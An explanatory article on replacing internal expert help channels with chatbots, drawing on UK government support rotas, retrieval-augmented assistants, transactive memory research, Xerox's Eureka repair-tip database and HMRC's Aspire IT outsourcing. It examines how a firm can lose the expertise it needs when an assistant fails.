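# Replacing internal expert help channels with chatbots and losing organizational fallback knowledge

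## How internal help channels work and what a firm falls back on

A help channel is any route by which employees put work questions to more knowledgeable colleagues, such as a service desk, phone line, shared mailbox, ticket queue or chat channel. The questions may concern a broken laptop, parental leave, the accounting treatment of a contract or an error in the firm's own software. Many firms now send such questions to a chatbot first, and some have closed older routes. A chatbot replies at any hour and spares the experts from repeating themselves. But those experts then see fewer questions, and the firm still needs them when the chatbot gives a wrong answer, breaks down or is asked about a problem that nobody has written about.

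### The channel before the assistant

Most large organizations sort support work into layers. The UK housing ministry, MHCLG, describes three for its digital services. First-line staff resolve basic enquiries, such as trouble signing in, and sort the rest. Second-line technical staff fix incidents such as timeouts. Third-line specialists, who come from the team responsible for the product, handle only complex problems such as a data breach or a complete outage. Passing a question up these lines is called escalation. Several of the ministry's teams use an outside contractor's contact centre to take calls and sort incoming tickets, so the people who hear the most questions may not work for the ministry.

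Engineering teams often take turns answering questions instead of having a separate first line. The Ministry of Justice's *How We Work* describes how this works in its Cloud Platform team, which runs shared hosting for the ministry's software. Each working day, one engineer becomes the "Hammer" and makes sure that somebody deals with every question in the #ask-cloud-platform chat channel. The Hammer need not know all the answers, and brings in colleagues with the relevant expertise. The Hammer does no planned project work that day, because constant switching makes it hard to finish anything and because a person deep in a problem stops noticing the channel. The ministry's *Duty Rota* sets the same rule for a sister team and limits each person to three duty days per planning cycle.

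Taking turns on support also trains people. *How we improved Technical Support at GOV.UK* (2015) describes a rota at the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) on which about twenty developers served in threes, partly so that junior members would quickly learn the common faults of the whole system. But nobody wanted the job. Developers worked with people they didn't know, knowledge could be lost when the team changed each week, and other teams had got used to leaving routine chores to support. GDS wrote a team charter, added a weekly handover meeting and got the teams responsible for the repetitive tasks to automate them where possible. The arguments for a human rota and for automating part of its work were therefore around years before language models could be used in help channels.

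### One question, with and without an assistant

Suppose a developer at the Ministry of Justice plans to release software at eight in the evening, and asks in #ask-cloud-platform that afternoon whom to contact if the release goes wrong. Under the ministry's *Cloud Platform Operational Processes*, advice that takes less than fifteen minutes stays in the channel, and longer work also gets a ticket. This question is quick enough not to need one. The Hammer replies that an engineer is on call until ten on weekdays and can be reached at a special email address, for critical incidents only. The engineer will work on a problem for up to an hour before leaving it for the next working day. An experienced Hammer might also warn, without being asked, that a colleague is upgrading the database that night and the release should wait. Everyone in the channel can read the exchange.

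Most AI assistants placed in front of such a channel use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes the usual preparation, in which software extracts the text from the organization's documents and splits it into chunks. A second model, the embedding model, converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning near one another, and the vectors are stored in a database. When the developer's question arrives, the software converts it into a vector too and fetches the nearest chunks. The language model receives the question and the chunks, writes a reply, and can show which documents the reply came from. In a newer "agentic" form of RAG, the language model runs searches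 itself, using tools such as web search, enterprise search and database queries.

The developer will get a good answer if the right passage is in the collection and is still true. The ministry last reviewed the page with the on-call hours in November 2024. The next review was due in May 2025, and the page now has a notice that its content might be out of date. The notice is at the bottom, far from the on-call hours, so the splitting step could easily put the two in different chunks. The model would then write a fluent answer from the hours without the notice. A link to the source helps only if the developer follows it and scrolls down. The assistant could mention the database upgrade only if somebody had announced it in a place the software searches.

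The last step is escalation to a person. In *ShopEase* (2026), a customer-support system design, the software decides whether to escalate after it retrieves the relevant policy and before it writes a reply. Escalation then depends largely on whether the software can detect a question it should not answer. Gartner analyst Tori Paulman told IT Brew that generative AI "is designed to produce an answer, even when it shouldn't". The IT Brew article, *IT help desks face new challenges as workplaces go all-in on AI*, lists wrong chatbot answers among the most common AI problems that now reach help desks. A developer who gets a wrong answer that looks right has no reason to ask for a person.

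Escalation can also get an employee an answer without improving the assistant. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposal for how people and AI agents should hand work to each other, gives an invented but plausible example. A firm of 500 people runs a RAG assistant that answers about 70% of questions adequately and passes the rest to subject-matter experts, the employees who are the last resort for questions in their field. An employee asks whether parental leave covers adoption. The documents do not settle it, so the question goes to HR, where somebody answers by email. Three weeks later another employee asks the same question, and the assistant still cannot answer it. The paper proposes that the software send the HR team a short multiple-choice question, with a deadline and a default, and add the answer to the assistant's collection. Answering takes the HR partner thirty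 seconds, but the firm must still have an HR partner who knows the policy.

### Three arrangements

Firms use the word "assistant" for three arrangements that differ in who sees the question.

An assistant may help the expert answer questions. A support staff member reads the question, gets a suggested reply or a relevant passage, and decides what to send. Staff can grow careless with suggestions, but they still read every question, and a person is responsible for each reply.

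An assistant may answer first, with a person taking the questions it doesn't resolve. Uber's Genie works this way in the company's engineering help channels. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) includes the official description of a similar US government chatbot, which uses IT documentation to handle "tier 1" (first-line) issues and guides users to the correct place. Experts then see only the questions the assistant doesn't resolve. Those are probably harder than average, and newcomers lose the easy ones, the kind GOV.UK's junior developers were supposed to learn from.

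The assistant may instead replace the human route, as when IBM closed its HR phone line and email in favour of an assistant named AskHR. SHRM, a professional body for human resources, surveyed HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 72% thought that non-technical barriers would prevent the full automation of their function even if every technical barrier vanished. Of those, 87% cited the preferences of the people HR serves. The respondents were judging the future of their own jobs, so the 72% figure warrants some caution.

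All three arrangements can use the same software, and a firm can drift from the second to the third without deciding to. If it leaves support jobs unfilled because the assistant has a high containment rate (the share of enquiries that never reach a person), the button for reaching a human may stay on the screen long after the people who could have answered have left. The important thing is whether an employee can reach someone who knows the answer in time to act on it.

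Surveys of assistant use rarely distinguish between the arrangements. The most direct figures come from ITSM.tools' *The State of AI in IT for 2026*, which the analyst firm produced with Atomicwork, a vendor of AI software for IT support, from two mainly North American surveys in late 2025. Among IT professionals, 74% reported AI in at least one service management team. Among the employees they serve, only 13% named an AI chatbot as their primary route to IT support, compared with 27% for the phone and 22% for email. The chatbot share has probably risen since. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people from May and June, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that 47% worked in organizations that were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, but that figure covers chatbots of every kind.

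### What a firm falls back on

Fallback knowledge is what people in a firm must still know and be able to do when the assistant fails, is wrong or is given a new problem. It has four parts, and a firm can keep one while losing another.

Written procedures are the most visible fallback. A RAG assistant also relies on them, so an error in them corrupts its answers and misleads the staff who take over from it. Documents can also become hard to find. *In Praise of Organizational Forgetting* (Easterby-Smith and Lyles, 2011) describes the archive of the glassmaker Pilkington, which kept old records in barcoded boxes. Each barcode identified the person who had deposited the box, but nobody had recorded what was inside. To find a record, searchers had to know what the depositor had worked on, and the depositor might have left the company or died.

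Tacit knowledge is what people use in practice but have not written down and may be unable to state. The Hammer's sense that tonight is a bad night for a release is partly tacit. Some of this knowledge can end up in text. *Hivemind* (2026) proposes a system in which employees' AI assistants share what their users have learned. The system would record decisions and the reasons for them as people work. According to the paper, these records hold only "residues" of tacit knowledge, the traces that surface in work with an AI system, and not all of what the philosopher Michael Polanyi meant by the term.

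Employees also need to know whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner coined the term transactive memory for a system in which group members know different things and each keeps a rough mental directory of who knows what. "You just have to remember who knows it," Wegner said in Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*. The Pilkington boxes were useless without such a directory.

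Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, list three ways people update their shared directory of who knows what. They agree who will be responsible for a subject, judge who is better at it, and notice who had access to the information first, longest or most recently. An open help channel supports all three because colleagues can see who is on duty, whose answers work and who dealt with the last outage.

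The same paper reports an experiment on imposing a new directory on a group that already has one. The researchers recruited 59 dating couples, kept some together and paired the others with strangers. Without talking, each pair studied 64 sentences from seven subjects, such as food, history and television, expecting to be tested together. The researchers told half the pairs which partner should remember which subjects. They then tested everyone separately and counted the items that at least one partner recalled.

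| | No subjects assigned | Subjects assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Real couples | 31.40 items | 23.75 items |
| Strangers | 27.64 items | 30.14 items |

Real couples did somewhat better than strangers when no plan was imposed, though Wegner and colleagues call that difference "not particularly robust". The larger effect was that real couples did worse when they had to follow an imposed plan. The researchers had predicted this, expecting partners to follow the new division some of the time and their old habits the rest, and to miss some items as a result. The experiment tested students memorizing trivia in one session, not staff using a service desk, and the researchers expected people to learn a new arrangement over time. Still, it gives a reason to expect trouble in the first weeks after a firm tells everyone to ask the assistant instead of their usual colleague.

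Over the longer term, the directory of who knows what could become outdated. The theoretical model in *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), a study of software teams, assumes that colleagues keep a team's transactive memory current by consulting each other, and that developers who ask an AI system do this less. A firm could design its system to counter this. In the *Hivemind* proposal, an employee who asks about a problem receives the reasoning a colleague recorded three months earlier, along with that colleague's name, so the employee at least learns who has dealt with the problem before.

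Finally, a firm needs enough staff to take the questions back. Providing one Hammer every working day takes the equivalent of a full-time engineer from the Ministry of Justice team. If a firm moves those hours to other work when it introduces the assistant, it must take people off that work when the assistant fails. Those people must also be able to do the job, which takes time to arrange. Engineers new to the ministry's on-call rota, for example, need a partner with enough knowledge and experience to support them. If nobody has answered questions for two years, the firm may struggle to find such a partner.

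### Organizational forgetting and the two questions

Management researchers use the term "organizational forgetting" for the loss of knowledge that a firm once had. Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004) built a theory of it from case studies of international strategic alliances in *Remembrance of Things Past?*. With Thomas Lawrence, they then wrote *Managing Organizational Forgetting* for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, which distinguishes accidental from purposeful forgetting and harmful from useful forgetting. A firm that has to reinvent or buy back knowledge it used to have pays for it twice, and can't spend that money on anything else. Easterby-Smith and Lyles use "forgetting" more narrowly, for losses that aren't necessarily intentional, and call deliberately discarding knowledge "unlearning".

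They also argue that firms worry too much about forgetting, since it helps them drop outdated practices. This applies to help channels too. Nobody needs to remember how to reset passwords on a system the firm has retired, and GOV.UK's developers were better off without the chores that other teams had left them. Forgetting matters when a firm accidentally loses knowledge it still needs. It can lose old knowledge when experts stop practising and their skill erodes, and new knowledge when an answer such as the one about adoption leave stays in somebody's email.

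The cases of firms and teams that follow therefore raise the questions of whether employees can rely on the answers they get and whether the expertise behind those answers survives. Expertise matters even when the assistant is very accurate, because people still have to write and correct the documents it draws on and decide the cases that no document covers, and because the assistant can go offline. The second question is also much harder to study. A firm can check a sample of its assistant's answers in an afternoon, but to find out whether its staff could still manage without the assistant, it has to make them try or wait for an outage.

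## Xerox repair technicians: what a database of expert answers could hold

In the 1990s, photocopier technicians at Xerox began writing their repair advice into a shared database called Eureka. It was a written help channel where a technician with a broken machine could search for an answer that a colleague on another continent had already worked out. A RAG assistant draws on similar collections, so its answers are likely to lack whatever Eureka could not hold. The case is also unusually well documented, because the anthropologist Julian Orr had studied how the technicians solved problems before the database existed.

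### How technicians solved hard faults

Orr came to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1979 to look after experimental machines, and by 1984 he was studying the company's service technicians. Stewart Brand retells the research in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, drawing on Orr's book *Talking About Machines* (1996) and many related papers.

Officially, a technician responded to a customer's call by looking up the machine's error code in the manual and following a decision tree of tests and replacements. Xerox adopted this kind of manual after 1975, when the end of the Vietnam War cut the supply of technicians with military training and the company planned to hire less skilled people. It soon gave up the hiring plan but kept the manuals, which gave instructions without explaining the reasons for them and contained nothing that technicians had learned in the field.

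The trees failed on faults the designers had not foreseen. Xerox had designed the 1075 copier, the main machine in Orr's study, for fewer than 40,000 copies a month, and some customers made six or seven times as many. About half of all problems came from the way people used the machines. Technicians valued the manual's circuit diagrams, which helped them trace causes, but for hard faults they relied on "war stories", short, dense accounts of how someone had tracked down a strange problem. They told these over meals and in front of broken machines. One technician kept a clean manual to show inspectors and a cheat sheet for repairs.

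One of the stories Orr recorded concerns the dicorotrons, four components that control the electric fields that form the copy. In older machines, a short circuit in a dicorotron could burn out a circuit board. Xerox brought out a new board that survived the short, but the fault then became much harder to find:

1. The short trips a safety cut-out in the power supply, and the machine crashes after about two cycles.
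2. When it restarts, it displays the code E053, which indicates a blown circuit breaker and can have many causes.
3. The manual's entry for E053 lists parts to replace. Dicorotrons are not among them, so the technician replaces the parts and the machine crashes again.
4. Now and then the machine also displays a second code, F066. It looks like a stray, but its entry in the manual leads to the dicorotrons.

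The storyteller and a colleague named Weber spent four hours on such a machine. They ran it until it crashed with both codes, checked the dicorotrons, found a dead one and replaced it. The lesson was then easy to write down: on a machine with the new boards, E053 may mean a bad dicorotron. It is much harder to write down why they kept crashing the machine for hours instead of trusting the manual.

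*Balancing Act* (2000), by John Seely Brown, who directed PARC, and the historian Paul Duguid, retells another of Orr's cases. A newly installed machine gave a different error message each time it failed, and the procedures for the individual messages didn't help. The technician called in a specialist, and the two spent the afternoon running the machine, noting its state at each crash and telling each other about similar faults, until one explanation fitted everything they had seen. According to Orr, technicians made most of the hard diagnoses by reinterpreting facts they already had, which is one reason they liked to work on such faults in pairs.

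### Learning by talking about repairs

Nine years earlier, Brown and Duguid (1991), in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, had argued that the way people work usually differs fundamentally from how their employers describe it in manuals, training programmes and job descriptions. An employer who relies on those descriptions will miss much of the learning. At Xerox, a good deal of it happened while technicians repaired machines and talked about repairs. As a group, the technicians knew more than any one of them did, and they knew each other's strengths, an example of transactive memory. Brown and Duguid call such a group a community of practice.

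If they are right, an employer who cuts the breakfast conversation to save time also cuts training. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Cox, 2007), a critical review of the literature on the case, cites Brown's recollection that one of Xerox's first reactions to Orr's findings was to put up posters telling people not to waste time on war stories.

Orr's study closely describes about a dozen people. Nobody compared technicians who talked over breakfast with technicians who didn't, so Brown and Duguid's statement that a quick breakfast can be worth hours of training is a judgement rather than a measurement. *Re-Embedding Situatedness*, a critique in Organization Science, uses Orr's technicians to show how management writers adopted theories of learning in communities but dropped the part about power. The technicians hid their notes because managers judged them by whether they followed the manual.

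Orr tried to help the technicians by making it easier for them to talk to each other. In a Colorado trial that grew out of a 1991 meeting, five work groups received portable radios, which managers were not allowed to use. After six months, the technicians reported that the radios helped them diagnose faults, find parts and train newcomers. Orr (2000) recalls in *Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society* that Xerox didn't accept these benefits because it wanted dollar savings. Xerox then ran its own test and found them. According to Brand, the company concluded that it could employ fewer technicians.

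### From an AI system to a database of tips

Eureka began as an artificial intelligence project at PARC, where researchers had spent years building an expert system, a program that diagnoses problems from knowledge its developers have encoded. When they showed it to technicians in 1991, the technicians called it ingenious but said it covered only common faults that everybody could already fix. Whalen and Bobrow (2011), who were developers of Eureka, report in *Communal knowledge sharing* that the team concluded technicians needed help with problems that were not in the repair documentation. Technicians were already inventing solutions and sharing them within their own groups, so the team concluded that the technicians could themselves be the expert system.

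Each entry in Eureka, called a tip, described a problem, its cause and its solution. Brand reprints one about a copier that jammed on coated paper and displayed a message that the paper was too narrow. The paper was actually going in at an angle, because it was too flat or its curl faced the wrong way. The author advises loading it curl down, "contrary to what we have been taught", and as a last resort coating one part with antistatic fluid, a treatment that lasts for 10,000 to 15,000 copies. The tip ends with the author's name, employee number and district, for anyone who has questions.

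Before a tip went into the database, its author refined it with a local expert. Technicians and engineers in a central review then accepted or rejected it, removed duplicates and consulted product specialists about disputes. Whalen and Bobrow consider this vetting by trusted peers, rather than headquarters staff, crucial to technicians' trust in the system.

Xerox France offered to pay for tips, but the technicians who helped design the system feared that payment would encourage quantity over quality, and chose to reward authors by putting their names on the tips instead. Technicians had reason to care about credit. One veteran had phoned in a suggestion years before, heard nothing for six months, then saw it in a company bulletin credited to the person who had taken the call, and submitted no more ideas. Payment may have returned in some places, since a technician whom Orr accompanied thought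 a tip earned "fifty dollars or something".

Managers at headquarters saw no value in Eureka, so PARC tried it in France, where technicians could reach it through the national Minitel network. Xerox France then gave it to all 1,300 of its technicians, and Canada followed in 1997. For the US launch in 1998, the developers wanted experienced users to visit other districts and talk to their peers. Xerox instead sent CD-ROMs to field managers to hand out, and use grew slowly. Cox finds it ironic that, in Bobrow and Whalen's 2002 account, management demanded such a fast rollout once it accepted Eureka that the developers had to cut short their work with users. Eureka eventually reached all 25,000 technicians worldwide.

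### How much Eureka saved

Nearly all the savings figures come from people who built, ran or promoted the system. *Xerox's Field Techs Share Tips*, in destinationCRM, relies on Tom Ruddy, Xerox's director of knowledge management for customer services. *Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge*, in KMWorld, is an analyst's nomination of Xerox for an award.

| Reported result | Basis |
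|---|---|
| About 10% lower parts cost and 10% less service time | Two-month French trial of 40 technicians with Eureka and 40 similar ones without it; developers' account in Brand |
| French service results 5–20% better than the European average | Developers' comparison of countries, in Brand; other causes possible |
| Parts and labour costs down by more than 5% in France | KMWorld; no method given |
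| Maintenance savings of 5–8% in Canada | Brand; no method given |
| 5% less time and 5% lower parts cost per call; $6–8 million a year | Ruddy's estimate in destinationCRM |
| $100 million in total by 2000 | Brown and Duguid; no source given |
| Over $100 million in a dozen years | Whalen and Bobrow, the developers |

The French trial is the strongest evidence because it had a comparison group. But it was small and short, Eureka's designers chose the participants, and the groups did not differ significantly on other measures, such as repeat visits. The $100 million in savings is harder to believe, at least for 2000. At Ruddy's rate, Xerox would have needed roughly 12 to 17 years to save that much, and Eureka was only about six years old in 2000, though Ruddy expected savings to rise as call centres joined Eureka.

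Ruddy also estimated that Eureka would save about 150,000 calls a year, a little over 1% of the total, since Xerox technicians made about a million calls a month. But those calls matter more than average, because Ruddy saw the main benefit in very long repairs, where technicians had resorted to trial and error.

The best-known anecdote about Eureka exists in at least three versions. In all of them, a tip from Canada saves a $40,000 colour copier in Brazil. In Brown and Duguid's version, an engineer replaces a 50-cent fuse, while in KMWorld's, technicians replace a 90-cent connector. In destinationCRM's version, which is the most detailed, a Montreal technician had discovered that two fuse holders tended to oxidize and needed an occasional wipe with alcohol. Ruddy found that tip after technicians in São Paulo had struggled with the machine for three days. Anyone who learned the repair from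 Brown and Duguid's version might replace the fuse without cleaning the holder. Details change when people retell a story, which is a good argument for having the original author write the repair down.

### What stayed out of the database

Orr observed technicians in Montreal and Vancouver who had access to Eureka. Almost all said it had been useful, but he rarely saw them use it, since most calls were routine and they could often ask a teammate. Brand cites other researchers who found that many technicians used Eureka to check which parts to bring before they set out. The findings may differ because the researchers observed different technicians.

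Fewer technicians wrote tips than read them. Only about 20% had contributed one, according to Orr, and KMWorld reports a similar share in France, where more than 250 of 1,300 service engineers had done so. The designers took the idea from the notes technicians wrote in their manuals and assumed people would be just as willing to write for a database. Orr, who had advised them, came to see this assumption as a mistake. A note in a manual is written beside the procedure it corrects. The author of a tip has to guess what a stranger will need to know, whereas a storyteller can add detail when a listener looks confused. Experienced technicians also found their own methods unremarkable, so they had trouble identifying anything to report.

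Two technicians illustrate the difference. One had 21 years of experience, had spent part of that time as a specialist advising others, and sent in a tip on the evening after solving an unusual problem. The other had been repairing the machines for only a few years. He enthusiastically described two good fixes to Orr, but his tone went flat when they discussed writing them up.

Eureka also left out most of what the teams had learned about dealing with customers. Brand suggests this was because the teams all worked on the same machines but had different customers. Cox adds that a global database could not hold the local history of individual machines, and objects to later accounts that call its entries "war stories". Orr's stories were spoken, improvised by several people and often about customers, whereas Eureka's entries were fixed and technical, and each belonged to one author. Cox also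 points to a commercial motive for playing down the difference. Xerox was selling Eureka as a product, and its public relations agency had recommended using PARC's research to repair the company's image. Cox accepts that Eureka worked, and the evidence above supports this, within limits.

### Can a firm capture tacit knowledge?

Polanyi wrote of tacit knowledge that "we can know more than we can tell". Read strongly, this means that no firm can put such knowledge into a database. Eureka's savings are weaker evidence against that claim than they seem, because technicians could easily state the lesson of the E053 fault or the oxidized fuse holder and had only lacked a good place to record it. The habits they found unremarkable are closer to what Polanyi meant, and those could get into Eureka only if somebody noticed them.

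A language model might find such habits even if the expert hasn't noticed them. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used existing conversations with pupils in the first to fifth grades, each ending with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step framework. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process.

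They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and gave each group different guidance. Each person saw three worked examples and replied to five mistakes. After exclusions, each group had 85 to 99 people. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers calculated how far the novices' scores fell below the experts' on the same mistakes.

| Guidance given to the novices | Average gap to the experts (points) |
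|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| GPT-4o's, without the conversations | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o's, from the conversations, in exactly three steps | 0.463 |
| The experts' own three-step framework | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's, from the conversations, in any number of steps | −0.088 |

Novices with the last kind of guidance scored about as well as the experts, though the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two were equal. Their gap with the experts was 0.517 points smaller than that of novices with the experts' own framework. Most of this gain was in caring, and the two groups of novices did not differ significantly on usefulness. GPT-4o's guidance had separate steps for acknowledging the pupil's effort and for ending with encouragement, while the experts' framework included encouragement within long lists of options. This difference can't fully explain the gain, because GPT-4o also wrote such steps when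 it had no conversations to learn from, and that guidance did no better than the experts' framework.

The experiment counts against the strong claim, since GPT-4o drew something from the experts' replies that their interviews had not brought out as well. But this mostly made the novices sound warmer. The experiment covered only one subject in one short session, so it can't show whether the novices would remember the guidance a month later. Nor did any pupils receive the replies, so whether they would have learned more mathematics is unknown. GPT-4o also graded work that followed its own advice, and might favour it. The researchers had eight experienced tutors rate 40 replies to check the scoring, and report consistent findings with other models.

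The three-step limit is relevant to Eureka. GPT-4o lost its advantage over the experts' framework when it had to fit its guidance into the same number of steps. Orr had doubts about a similar constraint, making technicians sort their experience into a database's fields.

The experiment would be harder to repeat with repair technicians. Tutors reply in text, so the conversations contained most of what they did. Orr once watched a technician begin a call by taking spoiled copies out of the customer's wastebasket and working out from them that the fault was not the one the customer had reported. The forms that technicians filed afterwards consisted mainly of numbers for the affected area, a crude description of the problem and a list of parts, so no model could learn from them to check the wastebasket. Office help channels leave better records, and some firms now capture answers from chat.

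### What still depended on working technicians

Eureka stored repair knowledge, so a technician could learn from someone in another country which part failed, under what conditions, and what to do about it, even if that person was off duty or had retired. For a known fault, this was often all the technician needed.

A person still had to deal with each new fault first. The trouble with E053 came from an improvement to the machine, so no collection of older tips could have contained the answer. KMWorld reports that Eureka was growing by more than 400 tips a month, so there were many new problems. Reviewers had to know the machines well enough to reject a plausible but wrong tip, and in Canada Xerox expected them to do this on top of their normal work. Readers had to decide whether a tip applied to the machine in front of them, and could contact its author if they were unsure. According to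 KMWorld's *Revisiting the Knowledge Company of the Year*, the clues that technicians passed around before Eureka were often just colleagues' names and phone numbers.

Orr worried that Eureka would make it easier for managers to forget all this. They could assume that the database handled knowledge sharing, and stop noticing the conversations through which technicians still did most of it. The same could happen with an assistant that has a high containment rate. But Xerox still had thousands of technicians repairing machines every day while it used Eureka, so the case can't show how quickly the tips would have gone out of date, or the technicians' skills faded, if the company had relied on the database and far fewer people.

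## Losing and rebuilding IT knowledge after outsourcing: HMRC and Clorox

Xerox's technicians kept repairing copiers while they used Eureka, so they kept learning. When a firm outsources its IT, the supplier's employees do the work and learn from it instead. The firm may then find it hard to judge what it is buying or to take the work back. A firm that replaces its help channel with an assistant runs a similar risk, but outsourcing has a much longer public record. One of the best-documented cases is Aspire, the contract through which the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), bought most of its IT.

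### The contract and its cost

The Inland Revenue signed the Aspire contract (Acquiring Strategic Partners for the Inland Revenue) with the IT company Capgemini in 2004. The department merged with HM Customs & Excise in 2005 to become HMRC, and the contract expanded to cover the customs systems a year later. Capgemini and its subcontractors, mainly Fujitsu and Accenture, ran most of the major tax systems and supplied desktop computers, telephones, printing, data centres and networks. Hodge (2014), the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, put the number of IT systems under the contract at 650 in the statement *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract*.

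The contract was supposed to last ten years, but in 2007 HMRC extended it to June 2017. When HMRC chose Capgemini's bid, it had assumed the contract would cost £4.1 billion. *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found that HMRC had paid £7.9 billion by March 2014 and estimated that the total would reach £10.4 billion by the end of the contract.

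Most of the extra £6.3 billion paid for more work. Merging the two departments' systems cost £1.0 billion, further changes and services £3.0 billion, and the three added years £2.3 billion. Lost knowledge could have affected whether HMRC ordered the right things and what it paid for them. Comparisons with other suppliers indicated that HMRC paid above market rates. The suppliers' profit margins averaged 16%, more than the department had expected in 2004, though HMRC considered that normal for the industry. Nobody has calculated how much of the overpayment, if any, HMRC would have avoided with better in-house engineers.

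### What HMRC could no longer judge for itself

The National Audit Office found that HMRC depended too much on its suppliers' technical capability between 2004 and 2012, and that this limited its ability to manage the contract commercially. A client needs someone who can say how long a job should take in order to challenge a supplier's quote. It also needs to know exactly what a piece of work consists of, and which other systems rely on it, before offering that work to a competitor.

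HMRC had left much of this knowledge with the suppliers. It took back responsibility for the overall design of its systems, and for how the parts worked together, only after 2012. It also wanted to manage Fujitsu and Accenture directly rather than through Capgemini, as before, partly because it needed to understand their services better before it could invite other companies to bid for them. HMRC and Capgemini changed the agreed scope, schedule or budget in over 80% of projects. The auditors thought this was more than normal and made it very difficult to hold the suppliers to account.

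Missing expertise explains only part of HMRC's weakness. Under pressure to cut spending, HMRC also gave up contractual rights in exchange for savings. In 2007 it gave up the right to withdraw services from Aspire. In 2009 it granted Capgemini and the subcontractors exclusivity and suspended its right to compare their prices with the market until 2011. A client with excellent engineers might have made the same deals. But competing bids and price comparisons also help a client learn what a service involves and what it should cost, so these concessions probably made the knowledge problem worse.

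The loss may also have begun before Aspire, since the Inland Revenue was already outsourcing its IT when it signed that contract. According to The Register (2014), Capgemini and Fujitsu inherited staff and work from HP, which had handled the work for the previous decade. Some of the work had therefore been outside the department for about twenty years by 2014, and there is no measurement of what the department's own staff knew at the start. The staff who moved to the new suppliers presumably took their knowledge of the tax systems with them.

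### Service improved while the dependence lasted

Aspire worked rather well for the people who used HMRC's computers. In 2007–08, the average full-time employee lost 2,736 working minutes, or about 46 hours, because IT was unavailable. By 2013–14 this had fallen to 387 minutes, less than a working day. The suppliers' service therefore improved a great deal during the years when HMRC depended on them too much. The comparison can't show whether outsourcing was better than what came before it, because the earlier figure comes from several years into the contract.

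Since April 2008, HMRC and Capgemini had also introduced 95% of major projects without a high-priority incident. One bad exception was a project to centralize the databases for Pay As You Earn, the system employers use to deduct income tax from wages. HMRC blamed its own processes for the problems, not the suppliers. Accountancy Age's *HMRC approach to IT maintenance could leave tax system in ‘havoc’* (2015) reports that nearly £1 billion of tax went uncollected because of the problems.

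The auditors concluded that Aspire had been an appropriate way to work through complex technical problems while limiting risk, but they objected to how HMRC managed it. National Audit Office head Amyas Morse called it essential that "the client retains the independent expertise to challenge the supplier". A client with few outages rarely uses that expertise, so it is easy to neglect. A firm with a popular chatbot can neglect its internal expertise for the same reason.

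### Taking the work and the people back

Backsourcing means bringing outsourced work back in-house. HMRC started on a small scale in January 2012, when it reached a non-binding agreement with Capgemini to take over the contracts with Fujitsu and Accenture, which were worth about £250 million a year. It then made little progress for almost three years. When the Public Accounts Committee questioned it in October 2014, HMRC promised to finish the negotiations by the end of the year. The contracts transferred to HMRC on 1 January 2015.

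The Public Accounts Committee found that HMRC seemed "overly complacent" about the scale of the change (*Managing and replacing the Aspire contract report published*, 2015), and Accountancy Age quotes the committee as having "little confidence" that HMRC could manage it. CIO's *HMRC not ready to replace £10bn Aspire contract, MPs warn* also includes a defence of HMRC's staff, which argues that most people underestimated how much talent HMRC had.

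HMRC scaled back its plans as it negotiated. The National Audit Office's *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016) sets out three successive business cases. In the table below, net present value is the expected savings minus the programme's costs, with later years given less weight.

| Business case | Services left with Aspire suppliers after June 2017 | Supplier staff to bring in-house | Net present value | Programme cost |
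|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | None | 3,100 | £372 million | £563 million |
| May 2015 | Three | 3,100 | £492 million | £557 million |
| November 2015 | Six | Undecided, but far fewer | £233–374 million | £654–694 million |

Several things changed between the first plan and the last. In February 2015, the Department for Work and Pensions announced that it would extend its own large IT contract. Capgemini took this to mean that the government had softened its policy against extensions, and asked for extensions on Aspire as a condition of releasing other services early. Ministers approved only the first transfer of staff and told HMRC to come back with other options for the rest. HMRC also had to raise more tax and cut its costs by 2020 while keeping its existing systems working. It accepted a less profitable plan because it thought it was safer.

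By 2016, HMRC planned to bring eight of Capgemini's and Fujitsu's services in-house before June 2017, buy another five under new contracts that July, and extend the existing contracts for five more until 2020. The extensions were due to end more than eight years after the first agreement about the subcontractors.

HMRC regained knowledge mainly by bringing in the people who had it. Three services transferred in December 2015, along with 228 supplier staff and contractors. HMRC judged that Capgemini's staff would be hard to replace, since they knew its old systems and other employers wanted them too. On average they also earned more than HMRC's own IT staff, though the difference was small once pensions and other benefits were included. HMRC set up a government-owned company, Revenue & Customs Digital Technology Services, to employ them, so that it could offer a private-sector mix of pay and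 pension without setting a precedent for the whole civil service. A government review concluded that the first transfer had succeeded. However, delay risked losing staff. Capgemini argued that negotiating one service at a time had made its staff uncertain about their future and that some had left. It had an interest in saying so, because it wanted a single agreement, but people who expect to be transferred do have a reason to look for other jobs.

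HMRC needed senior IT staff and specialist experience as well as technicians. In September 2015 it had about 1,400 people in its IT and digital group but was still looking for 20 senior IT staff. By April 2016 it had filled 18 of those posts permanently, eight of them from outside. The replacement programme needed an average of about 240 full-time staff for the rest of 2016, including around 100 from the private sector with experience of law, purchasing and moving services between suppliers. HMRC had also hired the consultancy Bain for an estimated £5–20 million over three years.

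According to the same 2016 report, HMRC had assessed 1,061 of its IT staff and found that, on average, they still had to become competent in a quarter of the skills their jobs required. Staff may never have needed some of those skills before, because HMRC was preparing for a new way of working with many suppliers and digital services. Without an earlier assessment, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from lost skills.

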